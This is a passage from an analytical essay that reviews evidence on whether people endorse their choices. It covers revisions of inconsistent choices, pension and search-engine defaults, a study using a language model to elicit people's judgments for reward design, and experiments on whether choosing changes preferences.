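Some of the data support the objection. Even after review, more than a fifth of choices were unstable across sessions, and many of Gerasimou's participants had ties in their preferences, which a strict ranking rules out. When students explained their revisions, they said in 45.7% of cases that they had made a mistake the first time, and in 38.4% that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues take the second answer to mean that people came to understand their preferences better. It could equally mean that the review changed their preferences, and the questionnaire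 could not distinguish between the two.

Review can still be useful despite this objection. People did not revise at random, since random changes would have created about as many new conflicts as they removed. A person can also build a preference during a review and then stand by it, which is all endorsement requires. But she can't treat the result as her verdict if a different but equally fair review would have led her to a different choice. The comparison across sessions tests this, and the students only partly passed.

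João Ferreira defends using people's "confirmed choices", the ones they say they would want to make again, as a guide to their welfare. On this view, an inconsistency is a mistake only if the person would take back one of the choices. A dinner guest who leaves the last apple, but would take an apple if there were two, would confirm both choices, so the inconsistency is not a mistake.

When Benjamin's students kept two conflicting choices, they said 56.8% of the time that the situations were different enough to justify it. One kind of conflict, in which people chose differently at age 50 depending on whether they had first turned down the safe investment at 35, was about as common at the end (14.2% of possible cases) as at the start (13.9%). Giving up a sure $100,000 might reasonably change how much someone is willing to risk later. But about as many students became more cautious as became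 bolder, so they didn't share a single reason for treating the cases differently.

People can also leave a conflict unrevised because they are tired. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's main experiment, participants left 31% of conflicts in place at their first opportunity to revise for a given axiom and 40% at their last, a difference that could be due to chance. In another version, where people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves instead of using a rule, the share rose from 33% to 65%. It is hard to believe that so many people became more committed to their inconsistencies over the hour. Ferreira's test therefore needs people to say that they stand by a choice, not just leave it unchanged.

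### Were people taking a hint?

When a researcher points out that two choices conflict, a participant may guess that she is supposed to fix them. Nielsen and Rehbeck could check for this using their control rules, because the screen described conflicts with those rules in the same words as conflicts with the axioms. If people had revised only because the screen pointed out a conflict, they would have revised towards the control rules as often as towards the axioms. In the laboratory, they resolved 47% of conflicts with an axiom in favour of the axiom, and 20% of conflicts with a control rule in favour of the rule.

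Their online follow-up, with 500 participants, is less reassuring. It tested only independence, the axiom that mixing the same third lottery into two others shouldn't change which one you prefer. Participants changed their lottery choices to fit this axiom in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its opposite in 31% as well. Those who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit the axiom as to drop it, while the better scorers did each about equally often. If the revisions came from careful thought, we would expect the reverse. Independence is probably the hardest of the six axioms to grasp, and online participants tend to pay less attention, so confused people may have followed whatever rule they were shown.

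Benjamin and colleagues used a different check, mixing in pairs of choices that already agreed. Students changed these only 1.9% of the time, so being asked to reconsider doesn't make people change their answers indiscriminately. The check doesn't rule out a wish to look consistent, because someone with that wish would leave matching choices alone and revise conflicting ones. The researchers point out that participants read on screen that they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other in another, and that identical options were labeled with the same letters in different frames. Students almost never said they had revised to please the experimenters, though people may not notice or admit such a motive.

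Better evidence comes from experiments that don't mention a conflict. Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman let people revise some of their earlier choices between risky options without explaining any rule, and an index of consistency rose from 0.676 to 0.761, where 1 is perfect. Alexia Gaudeul and Paolo Crosetto gave participants 20 seconds in which they could keep changing their choice, and the decoy effect appeared in their first choices but not in their final ones. So some inconsistencies fade when people get another look or more time. The larger changes in the other studies probably reflect both second thoughts and some pressure to be consistent.

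### Reflecting with the help of an AI system

Developers of AI systems often use people's judgments about examples to train a model of what those people want. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tried to get people to think before they judged. Their system uses a language model to talk with one person and then predict that person's judgments.

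In the first study, 21 participants watched characters in a simple farming game and decided whether one of them behaved respectfully, for instance when picking apples near other characters' orchards. The system first showed each participant a varied set of examples and prompted them to give an opinion on each and explain it. The language model then listed the features the participant seemed to be using and others they might consider, and the participant said which ones mattered to them and why.

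Next, the system looked for the example that it was least sure about. If *p*₁ is the probability that the model gives to "respectful" and *p*₀ the probability it gives to "disrespectful", then

uncertainty = 1 − |*p*₁ − *p*₀|

The uncertainty score is highest, at 1, when the probabilities are evenly split, and falls to 0.2 when they are 0.9 and 0.1. The participant explained her view of the most uncertain example, and the language model used the whole conversation to judge new examples. In a second study, nine people went through the same process with dilemmas in which a driverless car must harm one group or another.

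Each participant then labelled 50 scenarios, and Blair and colleagues compared the system's predictions with those labels. The system was 9–12% more accurate than a similar one that collected examples and explanations without the reflective conversation. The studies were small and used GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old.

The gain shows that the conversation contained useful information about how people would later label the scenarios. But every participant had the conversation before labelling anything, and the language model had suggested features for her to consider. The conversation may have helped her express a view she already held, or it may have given her a new one. Either way, a system with access to the conversation would predict her labels better. To separate these two possibilities, the researchers would need a second group who labelled the same scenarios without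 having the conversation first.

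## Default options in pension plans and web browsers

In the experiments described so far, people had to look at the options. Outside the laboratory, many people have an option only because it was the default, and they keep it for years without comparing it with the alternatives. Pension plans and search engines provide unusually good evidence on whether those people would endorse what they have.

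### Joining a pension plan by doing nothing

Many American employers offer a 401(k) plan, a pension into which employees pay part of their salary, often with a contribution from the employer. Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large health care and insurance company that changed its default on 1 April 1998. Before then, employees had to fill in a form or make a phone call to join, and decide how much to pay in and how to invest it. People hired after that date joined automatically unless they declined. By default, they paid 3% of their salary into a money market fund, a low-risk investment, but they could change the amount or the fund whenever they liked.

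The company also stopped making new staff wait a year before they could join, which might have raised participation by itself. Madrian and Shea therefore compared the new recruits with people hired over the previous 12 months, who could also join from April 1998 but had to enrol themselves. Goldin and Reck (2018) later analysed data from the same company in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* and reported participation rates of 49% when employees had to opt in and 86% when they had to opt out.

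The default also affected how much people saved. Many new recruits kept both the 3% rate and the money market fund, a combination that very few earlier employees had chosen. After an employee's first year, the company added 50 cents for every dollar she paid in, up to 6% of her salary. An employee earning $40,000 who stayed at 3% would pay in $1,200 a year and get $600 from the company, while at 6% she would pay in $2,400 and get $1,200. She may have had better uses for the money, but it is hard to believe that so many people would have chosen exactly this rate and fund without the default.

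Madrian and Shea think some employees never got round to changing the default and others took it as investment advice from the company. Goldin and Reck doubt that advice explains much, because employees who had joined under the old rules didn't move their contributions towards 3%. But those employees may not have noticed a default that applied only to new hires.

### Smaller savings than the enrolment figures suggest

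Automatic enrolment raises participation in pension plans much more than it raises savings. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic escalation or both. Under automatic escalation, an employee's contribution rate goes up regularly unless she objects. The researchers compared 62,430 people hired in the year after these changes with 55,937 hired in the year before. Extrapolating from employees' first year, they estimated that saving rose by an average of 2.6% of income. When they followed employees for longer and allowed for money that employees forfeited or withdrew, the estimate fell to 0.6%.

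Part of the gap closed because employees who had to enrol themselves gradually did so and raised their contributions. NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* shows participation among workers without automatic enrolment rising from about 25% after one month to about 80% within two years. Many people also rejected automatic contribution increases. Across 21 firms, 43% of employees accepted the first increase and 29% the third. Others left their jobs before earning the right to keep their employer's contributions, and departing employees withdrew 42% of the money in their accounts.

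The catching up suggests that many people who hadn't joined wanted a pension, and that the default mostly got them one sooner. The withdrawals are harder to interpret. Someone who empties her account between jobs may never have wanted to save, or she may need the money for rent. Choi and colleagues also describe a model in which people put too much weight on the present, so they put off opting out of the pension and then spend the savings as soon as they can. If that model is right, neither the enrolment nor the withdrawal would be a good guide to what people endorse.

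Nine firms is a small sample, and employees elsewhere may behave differently. In data from Vanguard, a large pension provider, 60–63% of employees accepted automatic contribution increases. When Choi and colleagues assumed similar rates at the five firms that used these increases, their estimate for those firms rose by only 0.4% of income. Their method also assumes that employees who leave a firm will save, withdraw and change jobs in the same way at their next employer.

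### Working out who wants the pension

Suppose 50 out of 100 employees enrol in a pension plan when they have to opt in, and 85 enrol when they have to opt out. If we infer preferences directly from choices, we have to conclude that 35 more employees want the same pension when enrolment is the default.

Goldin and Reck's method starts with the people who go against the default. Someone who takes the trouble to join an opt-in plan would presumably have stayed in an opt-out plan, and someone who leaves an opt-out plan would presumably never have joined an opt-in one. This divides the 100 employees as follows:

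| Behaviour | Employees | Wants to enrol? |
|---|---|---|
| Enrols under either default | 50 | Yes |
| Refuses under either default | 15 | No |
| Follows the default | 35 | Unknown |

The researcher doesn't need to see anyone under both defaults, as long as two similar groups each face one of them. Among the 65 people who choose consistently, 50 want to enrol, which is 77%. In general, if *p*₁ is the share who enrol under opt-in and *p*₂ is the share who enrol under opt-out,

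share of consistent choosers who want to enrol = *p*₁ / (*p*₁ + 1 − *p*₂)

The share of the whole staff who want a pension could be anywhere from 50%, if none of the people who follow the default want one, to 85%, if they all do.

These results depend on four assumptions:

- The default doesn't change what people prefer.
- The default a person faces is unrelated to what she would choose. This would fail if the company had started hiring keener savers just as it changed the plan.
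- Anyone who would choose the same option under either default prefers that option.
- The default never puts anyone off. Nobody joins an opt-in plan but would leave an opt-out one.

The first assumption rules out changes in people's preferences, so the method can't detect them. For example, an employee might come to value saving because the company enrolled her and she watched the balance grow.

The third assumption fails when someone makes the same mistake under both defaults. An impatient employee might refuse the pension either way and wish at 60 that he hadn't, but the method would count him as someone who doesn't want one.

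If we drop the fourth assumption, the range gets much wider. Up to 15 of the people who enrol under opt-in could be contrarians who would leave an opt-out plan. In that case, only 35 people would enrol under both defaults, nobody would refuse under both, and we would know nothing about the preferences of the other 65. The share who want a pension could be anywhere from 35% to 100%. But even without this assumption, at least 77% of the consistent choosers must want to enrol. Counting contrarians as consistent choosers adds equally to the numbers who seem to want the pension and who seem not to, which pulls the estimate towards 50%.

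In the company's actual figures, 63.2% of employees chose consistently, and 77.7% of those wanted to enrol. Goldin and Reck found evidence that the employees who followed the default had different preferences from those who chose consistently. Groups of employees who were more likely to choose consistently were also more likely to want the pension.

Two methods were used to estimate how many of the employees who followed the default wanted to enrol. The first assumed that they had the same preferences as consistent choosers of the same age, sex, race and pay. It gave an estimate of 71% for those who followed the default and 75% for the whole staff. The second assumed that people follow the default when they have little to gain by opposing it, and gave estimates of 56% and 69%. Both methods suggest that most employees wanted the pension, but their estimates for those who followed the default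 differ by 15 percentage points.

An experiment that makes it easier to go against the default could help show what people who tend to follow it prefer. Goldin and Reck give an invented example about privacy settings, in which 40% of customers share their data under opt-in and 65% under opt-out. With simpler settings, the figures become 45% and 50%. The share of customers who make the same choice under either default rises from 75% to 95%. Of the extra 20 people in every 100, 5 share their data and 15 refuse. A quarter of this group therefore want to share their data, compared with 53% of the customers who were already consistent.

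Some researchers would object that people who follow the default have no preference that should count. Goldin and Reck allow for this view, under which the analysis can stop at the 77.7% figure. But a new recruit with no preference about pensions might form one if someone explained the employer's contributions to her.

### How much do nudges usually change?

The pension default is a famous example of a nudge, a change in how choices are presented that is meant to influence people without removing options or changing prices much. Three papers published in 2022 differ on how much nudges typically affect behavior.

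Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which is small to medium by convention. They also found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data with a stronger correction for this bias. They estimated an average effect of 0.04 and could not rule out zero.

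Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided some of the problem of selective publication by getting the records of every trial run by two large American "nudge units", which test nudges for government agencies. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, nudges increased the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points on average. In a comparison sample of trials from academic journals, the average increase was 8.7 points. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication.

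These averages combine very different methods. The nudge units mostly reworded letters and emails. Mertens and colleagues found that changing the structure of a choice, such as by setting a default, worked better than giving people information. Even the reanalysis by Maier and colleagues found the evidence on structural changes inconclusive rather than clearly negative. The dispute therefore gives us little reason to doubt the 37-point jump at the pension company, but it suggests that a typical nudge will have a much smaller effect.

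### Do Google users want Google?

Google handles about 90% of web searches worldwide and spends about $26 billion a year to be the default on browsers and Android phones. Its users may prefer it, or they may have stayed because they never thought about the choice or tried anything else.

To separate these explanations, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, recruited Americans who used the Chrome or Edge browser on a desktop or laptop. In spring 2024, 2,354 of them installed an extension that recorded their searches. The results cover the 1,461 who met the study's conditions and kept the extension for two months. Of these, 96% used Google at the start, and the researchers randomly assigned them to four groups:

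- The control group learned how to change their bookmarks, which had nothing to do with search engines.
- The active choice group said which search engine they wanted as their default and then followed instructions for setting it.
- The default change group could earn $10 by switching to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, for two days. They received no reminder to switch back.
- The switch bonus group could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks. They then had to make an active choice, with no money attached.

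In the active choice group, only 1.2% of Google users chose Bing. This seems to show that nearly everyone already had the search engine they wanted.

The switch bonus group's results are evidence against that conclusion. Of those offered $10, 58% switched to Bing, and 33% of the people who switched chose to keep it after the two weeks. People who accept $10 to use Bing probably dislike it less than those who refuse, so comparing the 33% with the 1.2% exaggerates the effect of trying it. Comparing the whole groups, including the people who refused, is fairer. In the last week of the experiment, Bing had 22% of searches in the switch bonus group and 2.5% in the active choice group. Both groups had faced the same active choice, but the switch bonus group had first been offered $10 to try Bing.

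In the default change group, 81% accepted the $10. Among those who complied, Bing's share of searches fell from 100% to 66% after a week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. When the researchers asked some of those who stayed with Bing why, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or couldn't be bothered.

If we apply those answers to everyone who complied, about 17 of every 100 people were still using Bing because they liked it, and 19 because they hadn't got round to switching. Both kinds of user would have similar search records. Comparing the experiment's groups also points to inertia. A month in, Bing had 40% of searches in the whole default change group and 22% in the switch bonus group. The default change group had to use Bing for only two days, but nobody asked them to choose again afterwards.

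### Choosing freely without knowing the alternatives

An active choice makes people pay attention, but it doesn't give them the information about the other options that endorsement requires.

Google users seem to have underestimated Bing. Before trying Bing, those who accepted $10 rated the two search engines on a scale from −2 (Google is a lot better) to 2 (Bing is a lot better). Their average rating for overall quality was −1.43, and it rose by 0.53 after two weeks with Bing. For some participants, the extension reversed the order of Bing's results on each page without their knowledge. After two weeks, they rated the relevance of these worsened results only slightly lower than they had rated Bing's before trying it, which suggests they had expected ordinary Bing to be nearly as bad.

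This is a problem for Goldin and Reck's third assumption. Someone who keeps Google when it is the default, and picks it again on a choice screen, has chosen consistently. But if she has never used Bing, both choices may rest on the same mistaken belief. Her consistency shows that the default didn't cause her choice, but doesn't show that she would choose Google with better information.

Allcott and colleagues build this distinction into their model. Let *S*(*q*) be the share of people who would choose Bing if they believed its quality, relative to Google's, was *q*. Let *φ* be the share of people who never think about their search engine, and *c* the nuisance of switching. For Chrome users, whose default is Google, Bing's share in each situation is:

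Google as the default: (1 − *φ*) × *S*(believed quality − *c*)

Active choice: *S*(believed quality)

Informed active choice: *S*(true quality)

The estimates are 34% for *φ* and less than a cent for *c*. In the model, Bing's share of Chrome users is 1.3% when Google is the default, 2.7% when users make an active choice, and 18% when that choice is also informed. Most of the increase therefore comes from correcting people's beliefs about Bing, which a choice screen doesn't do.

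However, people may have changed their tastes instead of their beliefs. When asked why they had kept Bing, 66% of the switch bonus users said it was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it (they could give more than one reason). The first answer suggests they had learned something about Bing. The second could mean they had learned how to use it, or that using it had made them like it more, which would be a preference shift.

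Allcott and colleagues tested versions of their model in which people form habits instead of learning. The predicted market shares barely changed, though in one version people benefited less from trying Bing. Which version is right may not matter much for competition policy, but it does matter for whether people endorse their choice, because if two weeks of using Bing created the preference for it, two more weeks of using Google might reverse that preference.

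It is also unclear what people had learned. Reversing the order of the search results made people rate Bing lower but reduced its share of use by only 3.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. People may care more about other features than about the order of the results, or they may have grown used to Bing.

### What would different defaults be worth to users?

The payments people accepted also give a rough measure of how strongly they preferred one search engine. At $1, Bing got 31% of the group's searches, so many people must have been nearly indifferent. But at $25 it still got only 74%, so others must have strongly disliked the idea of leaving Google. According to the model, the typical Chrome user would need to be paid $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks.

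Allcott and colleagues used these estimates to predict how several policies would affect the American desktop market. Consumer surplus is the dollar value people get from the search engine they use.

| Policy | Google's share | Change in consumer surplus per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| Current defaults | 88.9% | $0 |
| Active choice for everyone | 89.1% | +$5.47 |
| Informed active choice for everyone | 75.8% | +$5.92 |
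| Choice screen on Chrome only | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Bing as the default everywhere | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Bing as the default for two weeks, then a choice screen on Chrome | 74.1% | +$0.06 |

Requiring everyone to actively choose a search engine would slightly increase Google's share and make users better off. Most of the benefit would go to Edge users, whose default search engine is Bing. Some of them strongly prefer Google but have never switched, so they have a large selection gap. In the experiment, 14% of Bing users switched to Google when they had to choose. However, only 65 people in the results started on Bing, so the $5.47 figure is based on a small sample.

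Giving people accurate information moves many Chrome users to Bing, but on average they gain little, because most of those who switch were nearly indifferent. An informed active choice would be worth only 61 cents a year to the average Chrome user. Ignorance leads many people to choose a search engine they wouldn't endorse, but for most of them the selection gap is small.

Making Bing the default everywhere would do much more harm, because inattentive people who strongly prefer Google would be stuck with Bing. The estimated loss depends partly on the researchers' assumption that nobody would need to be paid more than $25 to use Bing for two weeks. Raising this limit to $50 would increase the estimate to about $110 a year.

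The final policy in the table, a delayed choice screen, would let people try Bing and then require them to choose. Google's share would fall by about 15 points, with almost no change in consumer surplus. Some users would spend two weeks with a search engine they dislike, and others would find one they slightly prefer. The researchers assume that people would repeat this process every six years, when they replace their computer. In ProMarket, an online publication about competition policy, the researchers suggest combining the delayed choice screen with a ban on dominant firms paying to be the default.

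Most people already know Google, so a delayed choice, made after trying another search engine, would be better informed than an immediate one. But someone would still have to choose which search engine people try first. A person who would most endorse a third search engine could try Bing and return to Google without ever learning that she would endorse the third more. The model can't measure this omission gap because it includes only Google and Bing.

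The estimates also leave out phones, where switching may be harder, and the participants were younger and better educated than American adults in general. Reweighting the sample to match the age, income and education of computer users led to similar conclusions, but people who join online survey panels may differ from others in ways that reweighting can't correct.

### Choice screens outside the experiment

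Europe has tried something close to the active choice treatment. After a ruling by the European Commission, Google began showing choice screens to Android users in April 2019. Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025) explain in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* that users saw one list of search apps and another of browsers when they first opened Google's app store after an update. They could install as many as they liked alongside the apps already on the phone. Google later replaced this with a screen on which competing search engines paid to appear.

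Decarolis and colleagues estimate that the European measures reduced Google's share by less than 1 percentage point, while measures in Russia and Turkey reduced it by more than 10. Russia also used a choice screen, as they note in a VoxEU column, so these screens don't always fail. They attribute the differences to factors such as how many users each measure covered and local market conditions. One such condition may be that Russians already knew Yandex, a popular Russian search engine. That would fit the American results, since a choice screen should change more people's choices when they know the alternatives.

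People may also be readier to change browsers than search engines. Takshashila Institution's *Browser Choice vs Defaults* (2026) reports on a study of the browser choice screens that European law now requires on phones. Many users in the study did not stick with the browser already installed. But moving away from a default doesn't show that someone endorses the replacement. In a simulated test by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, the design of the choice screen and the order of the browsers on it affected which one people picked, so some people who leave a default may be influenced by the list instead.

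*Competition by Design* (Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, 2026) describes an experiment that could measure some of these effects on iPhones. One group of participants chooses from a list of five search engines that includes Google, another sees the same list with Google at the end, and a third sees a list without Google. A fourth group gets DuckDuckGo, a smaller search engine, as the default. The researchers were still collecting data when they described the study. After a delay, they plan to record which search engine each participant still uses and ask whether the participant's opinion of it has improved.

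## Whether choosing an option makes people prefer it

People who kept Bing after trying it for two weeks had learned about it, or at least got used to it. Choosing an option might also make people want it more, even if they have never experienced it. If so, a curator who steers someone towards an option also makes that person a little fonder of it, and the person's selection gap may shrink after the choice. Psychologists have tested this idea since the 1950s, and whether it holds seems to depend on what people are choosing and what they believe about their choice.

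### Explaining a choice they never made

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues published an experiment in which 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead. People noticed 13% of these swaps immediately, and no more than 26% even counting suspicions voiced later. In the other cases, people accepted the face they had turned down and explained why they had preferred it. The researchers called this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

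People might give a mistaken explanation and soon forget it. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) tested whether the swap also affects what people want afterwards. They showed 40 people 15 pairs of faces, each pair for four seconds, and asked them to choose one face from each. For six pairs, they asked participants to explain their choice, and for three of those six they swapped the photographs first. After each explanation, participants rated both faces out of 10. They then chose from all 15 pairs again, without any swaps, and finally rated every face on its own.

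Participants noticed 11% of the swaps immediately and another 9% when they saw the face they had really chosen. At the end of the experiment, they claimed to have found something odd in a further 13% of cases. The table includes all the swaps, noticed or not.

| Measure | No swap | Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the same face the second time | 93.3% | 56.6% |
| First rating: face originally chosen minus face originally rejected | +1.49 | −0.35 |
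| Final rating: same difference | +1.2 | +0.2 |

Most of the change in the final ratings came from the rejected faces. They scored 5.2 on average after a swap and 4.6 without one, while the scores of the originally chosen faces barely differed.

When people missed the swap, they returned to their original choice 43.8% of the time, compared with 82.5% when they noticed it. This comparison is not fully reliable, because people may be more likely to miss a swap when they hardly cared which face they got. The figures in the table don't have this problem, because the experimenters picked at random which pairs to swap.

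Extra viewing time could also explain the result, because someone who receives the wrong photograph spends longer looking at it, and people tend to like things more after seeing them more. To test this, Johansson and colleagues ran a second experiment. Twenty people went through the usual trick, and another 20 looked at one face from each of the six pairs for 10 seconds, knowing whether it was the one they had chosen. After a swap, people repeated their original choice 61.6% of the time, compared with 78.3% when they had knowingly looked at the rejected face.

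The researchers' conclusion that exposure can't be the mechanism seems a little strong. Looking at the rejected face instead of the chosen one lowered consistency from 88.3% to 78.3%, which could be due to chance or a real effect. The tests also treat each person's six trials as independent, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. This hardly matters for the 37-point gap in the first experiment, which is large, but the exposure comparison only just reached statistical significance.

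How long the change lasts is also unclear. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a 2014 replication in Singapore, used a computer instead of a card trick. Many participants missed swaps even after they had caught one. But when participants rated the faces two weeks later, the swaps had no detectable effect on their ratings.

These results show that people changed what they picked and how they rated it. It is harder to say whether this counts as a change in preference, because endorsing a choice requires relevant information, and the experimenter's swapping of the photographs is surely relevant. Johansson and colleagues revealed the swap only after the final ratings. On learning of it, some participants might have returned to their first choice, while others might have said they now liked the second face anyway.

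### Why a second rating can mislead

The older evidence comes from the free-choice design, which the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. Participants rate or rank a set of items, choose between two they rated or ranked similarly, and then rate or rank the whole set again. Typically, the chosen item's rating or rank goes up and the rejected item's goes down. Psychologists call this the spreading of alternatives, and for half a century they took it as evidence that choosing changes preferences.

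Two theories explain why choosing an option might make people prefer it. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people feel uncomfortable about the good points of what they gave up and the bad points of what they took, so they revise their opinions to match the choice. According to self-perception theory, people work out what they like partly by observing what they do. For example, a shopper may remember buying a shampoo but forget that she bought it because it was discounted, and so infer that she likes it.

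Chen and Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the design can produce spreading even if nobody's preferences change. Ratings are imprecise, so people rarely like two items with the same rating exactly equally, and their choice is a clue to which one they liked more all along.

Suppose 100 people each rate two posters, A and B, at 6 out of 10. The tie is an accident. Half of them really like A at 7 and B at 5, the other half like B at 7 and A at 5, and every rating happened to be a point off. When they choose, 80 take the poster they really like more, and 20 take the other one through haste or inattention. They then rate the posters again, and this time the errors average out to zero. The average second ratings are:

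chosen poster: 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.6

rejected poster: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 7 = 5.4

The chosen posters seem to have gained 0.6 points and the rejected ones to have lost 0.6, a spread of 1.2 points, although nobody has changed her mind. More generally, if people's true likings lie *d* points above and below the shared first rating, and a share *q* of them choose the poster they like more,

spread = 2*d*(2*q* − 1)

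The spread disappears if the first ratings are exact (*d* = 0) or if people choose at random (*q* = ½), but neither is likely in any real experiment.

The same reasoning applies to experiments that measure a second choice instead of a second rating. In one study, four-year-olds chose between two stickers, A and B, that they seemed to like equally. Those who chose A then chose between B and a third sticker, C, which they seemed to like just as much. They took B only 37% of the time, as if rejecting it had made them like it less. But if a child has any ranking of the three stickers, three of the six possible orders put A above B, and two of those three also put C above B. We should therefore expect the children to take B about a third of the time even if their preferences don't change.

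Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that the mathematical proof behind Chen and Risen's objection does not hold in general. It holds when the two items' first ratings are equal, as in the poster example, but when they are further apart, the bias can go the other way. A large gap between the first ratings is often partly luck, so it tends to shrink on the second rating. Since most people choose the item they rated higher, the chosen and rejected items then seem to move closer together.

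Alós-Ferrer and Shi accept that the original design is flawed, but argue that decades of positive results are still informative because the bias doesn't always favour a positive result. This is only modestly reassuring, because researchers usually picked pairs with close ratings, where the bias does tend to favour one. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated people with fixed preferences and found more spreading after difficult choices than after easy ones, a pattern psychologists had long treated as a sign of dissonance.

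### Designs that separate the choice from the clue

One solution is to have people choose after the second rating instead of before it. In the poster example, the same 80 people would choose the poster they like more, and sorting the ratings by those later choices would again give a spread of 1.2 points. The choice can't have caused that spread, because it came after both ratings. If people who choose before the second rating show a spread of 1.5, only the extra 0.3 could be an effect of choosing.

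Chen and Risen did this with art prints. Participants ranked 15 prints and chose between those they had placed seventh and ninth, either before or after ranking the whole set again. In the first experiment, with 80 people, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 2.20 places when the choice came first and by 1.75 when it came last, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But participants made 12 choices and knew they would get only one of the posters, so they may have felt little need to justify any single choice. In the second experiment, 100 people made only two choices and expected to receive both posters. The prints moved apart by 1.94 places when the choice came first and by 0.94 when it came last, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The design therefore accounted for about half of the 1.94 places, and the rest may have been a real effect of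 choosing.

Another solution is to make sure the choice can't reflect the person's tastes. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, asked 21 people to rate how happy they would be to visit each of 80 holiday destinations. The researchers then told participants that pairs of destinations would flash on the screen too briefly to see, and asked them to choose the left or right one anyway. The screen actually showed only strings of symbols. After each choice, the computer displayed two destinations, most often a pair the participant had rated equally, and marked the one the participant had supposedly picked.

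People rated the destinations they thought they had chosen higher the second time, though by well under a fifth of a point on a six-point scale. Their ratings of the rejected destinations didn't fall. In two further experiments, with 19 and 20 people, participants knew the computer was choosing for them, and their ratings didn't change. According to Johansson and colleagues, a 2012 follow-up by Sharot's team found some of the changes still present up to three years after the blind choice. That is surprisingly long for such a small effect, especially since choice blindness in the Singapore study left no trace after two weeks.

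Not every team has found the effect. In *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression* (2017), 44 people made blind choices between pictures of landscapes, and their ratings stayed the same. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* also reports no effect of choosing, in an experiment where participants compared the items directly instead of rating each one separately.

Individual experiments will often miss an effect this small, so the combined results matter more. Izuma and Murayama (2013) pooled the four corrected studies they had and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and found an average of 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49. They found no evidence that selective publication could explain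 the result. The studies averaged only about 51 participants, which is a reason for some caution, but this many corrected experiments would be unlikely to find an effect in the same direction if none existed.

### A large test with money at stake

In the largest single test, *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) found no evidence that choosing an option makes people prefer it. They objected that earlier studies had mostly used hypothetical choices, vague options such as the name of a holiday destination, and some form of deception. Their experiment used real lotteries, and a journal evaluated their plan before they collected any data.

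The experiment controlled what people chose without lying to them. One of the target lotteries gave a 32% chance of £4.70 and otherwise paid £1.50. Some participants had to choose between it and a plainly worse lottery, such as one with only a 27% chance of the same prize. Others had to choose between it and a plainly better one, such as one with a 37% chance. Anyone who prefers more money to less would choose the target in the first case and reject it in the second, so chance alone determined who had chosen it. Everyone then chose between the target and a new lottery that was neither plainly better nor plainly worse, which gave a 38% chance of £3.70 and otherwise paid £1.70.

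Each participant went through eight sets of lotteries like this. The researchers excluded anyone who had ever picked a plainly worse lottery, which left 586 people. Those who had earlier chosen the targets picked them over the new lotteries an average of 6.05 times out of 8, compared with 6.02 for those who had earlier rejected them and 6.06 for a separate group that had never seen them before. The first two groups differed by at most about 3 percentage points on each of the eight pairs.

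Alós-Ferrer and Granic calculated that they needed 650 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and they ended up with slightly fewer. They would still probably have detected an effect as large as the 0.40 that Enisman and colleagues report. Alós-Ferrer and Granic conclude that an effect of mere choice either doesn't exist in economic decisions or is too small to matter.

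### Why lotteries might be different

Real money doesn't seem to be the explanation. Voigt, Murawski and Bode (2017), in *Endogenous Formation of Preferences*, asked people who had fasted for at least four hours to bid for snacks, using up to 4 Australian dollars that the researchers had given them. After the experiment, the computer drew a random price for one snack. A participant who had bid at least that much bought the snack at that price, so the best strategy was to bid exactly what each snack was worth to her. Between two rounds of bidding, participants chose between snacks they had bid similar amounts for. Like Chen and Risen, the researchers also looked at pairs that people chose between only after the second round.

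Compared with those later pairs, bids for chosen snacks rose by about 16 cents and bids for rejected snacks fell by about 23 cents, which are noticeable changes given an average bid of $1.78. The effect also appeared in a second experiment, at least for snacks that people could really buy. But when other participants rated how much they liked the snacks, choosing had no effect beyond the statistical bias. Voigt and colleagues suggest that ratings without consequences are too unreliable to reveal a change. In their first experiment, the correlation between people's two ratings of a snack was 0.13, compared with 0.87 for real bids.

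A better explanation might be that people know less about what a snack or a face is worth to them than about what a lottery pays. The screen showed every prize and probability in the lotteries, so participants didn't need to consult their past behaviour to know what was on offer. To judge a holiday in Greece, a participant has to imagine the weather, the food and the company, and remembering that she chose it could easily sway her. This fits Slovic's suggestion that people construct preferences mainly when the options are complex or unfamiliar.

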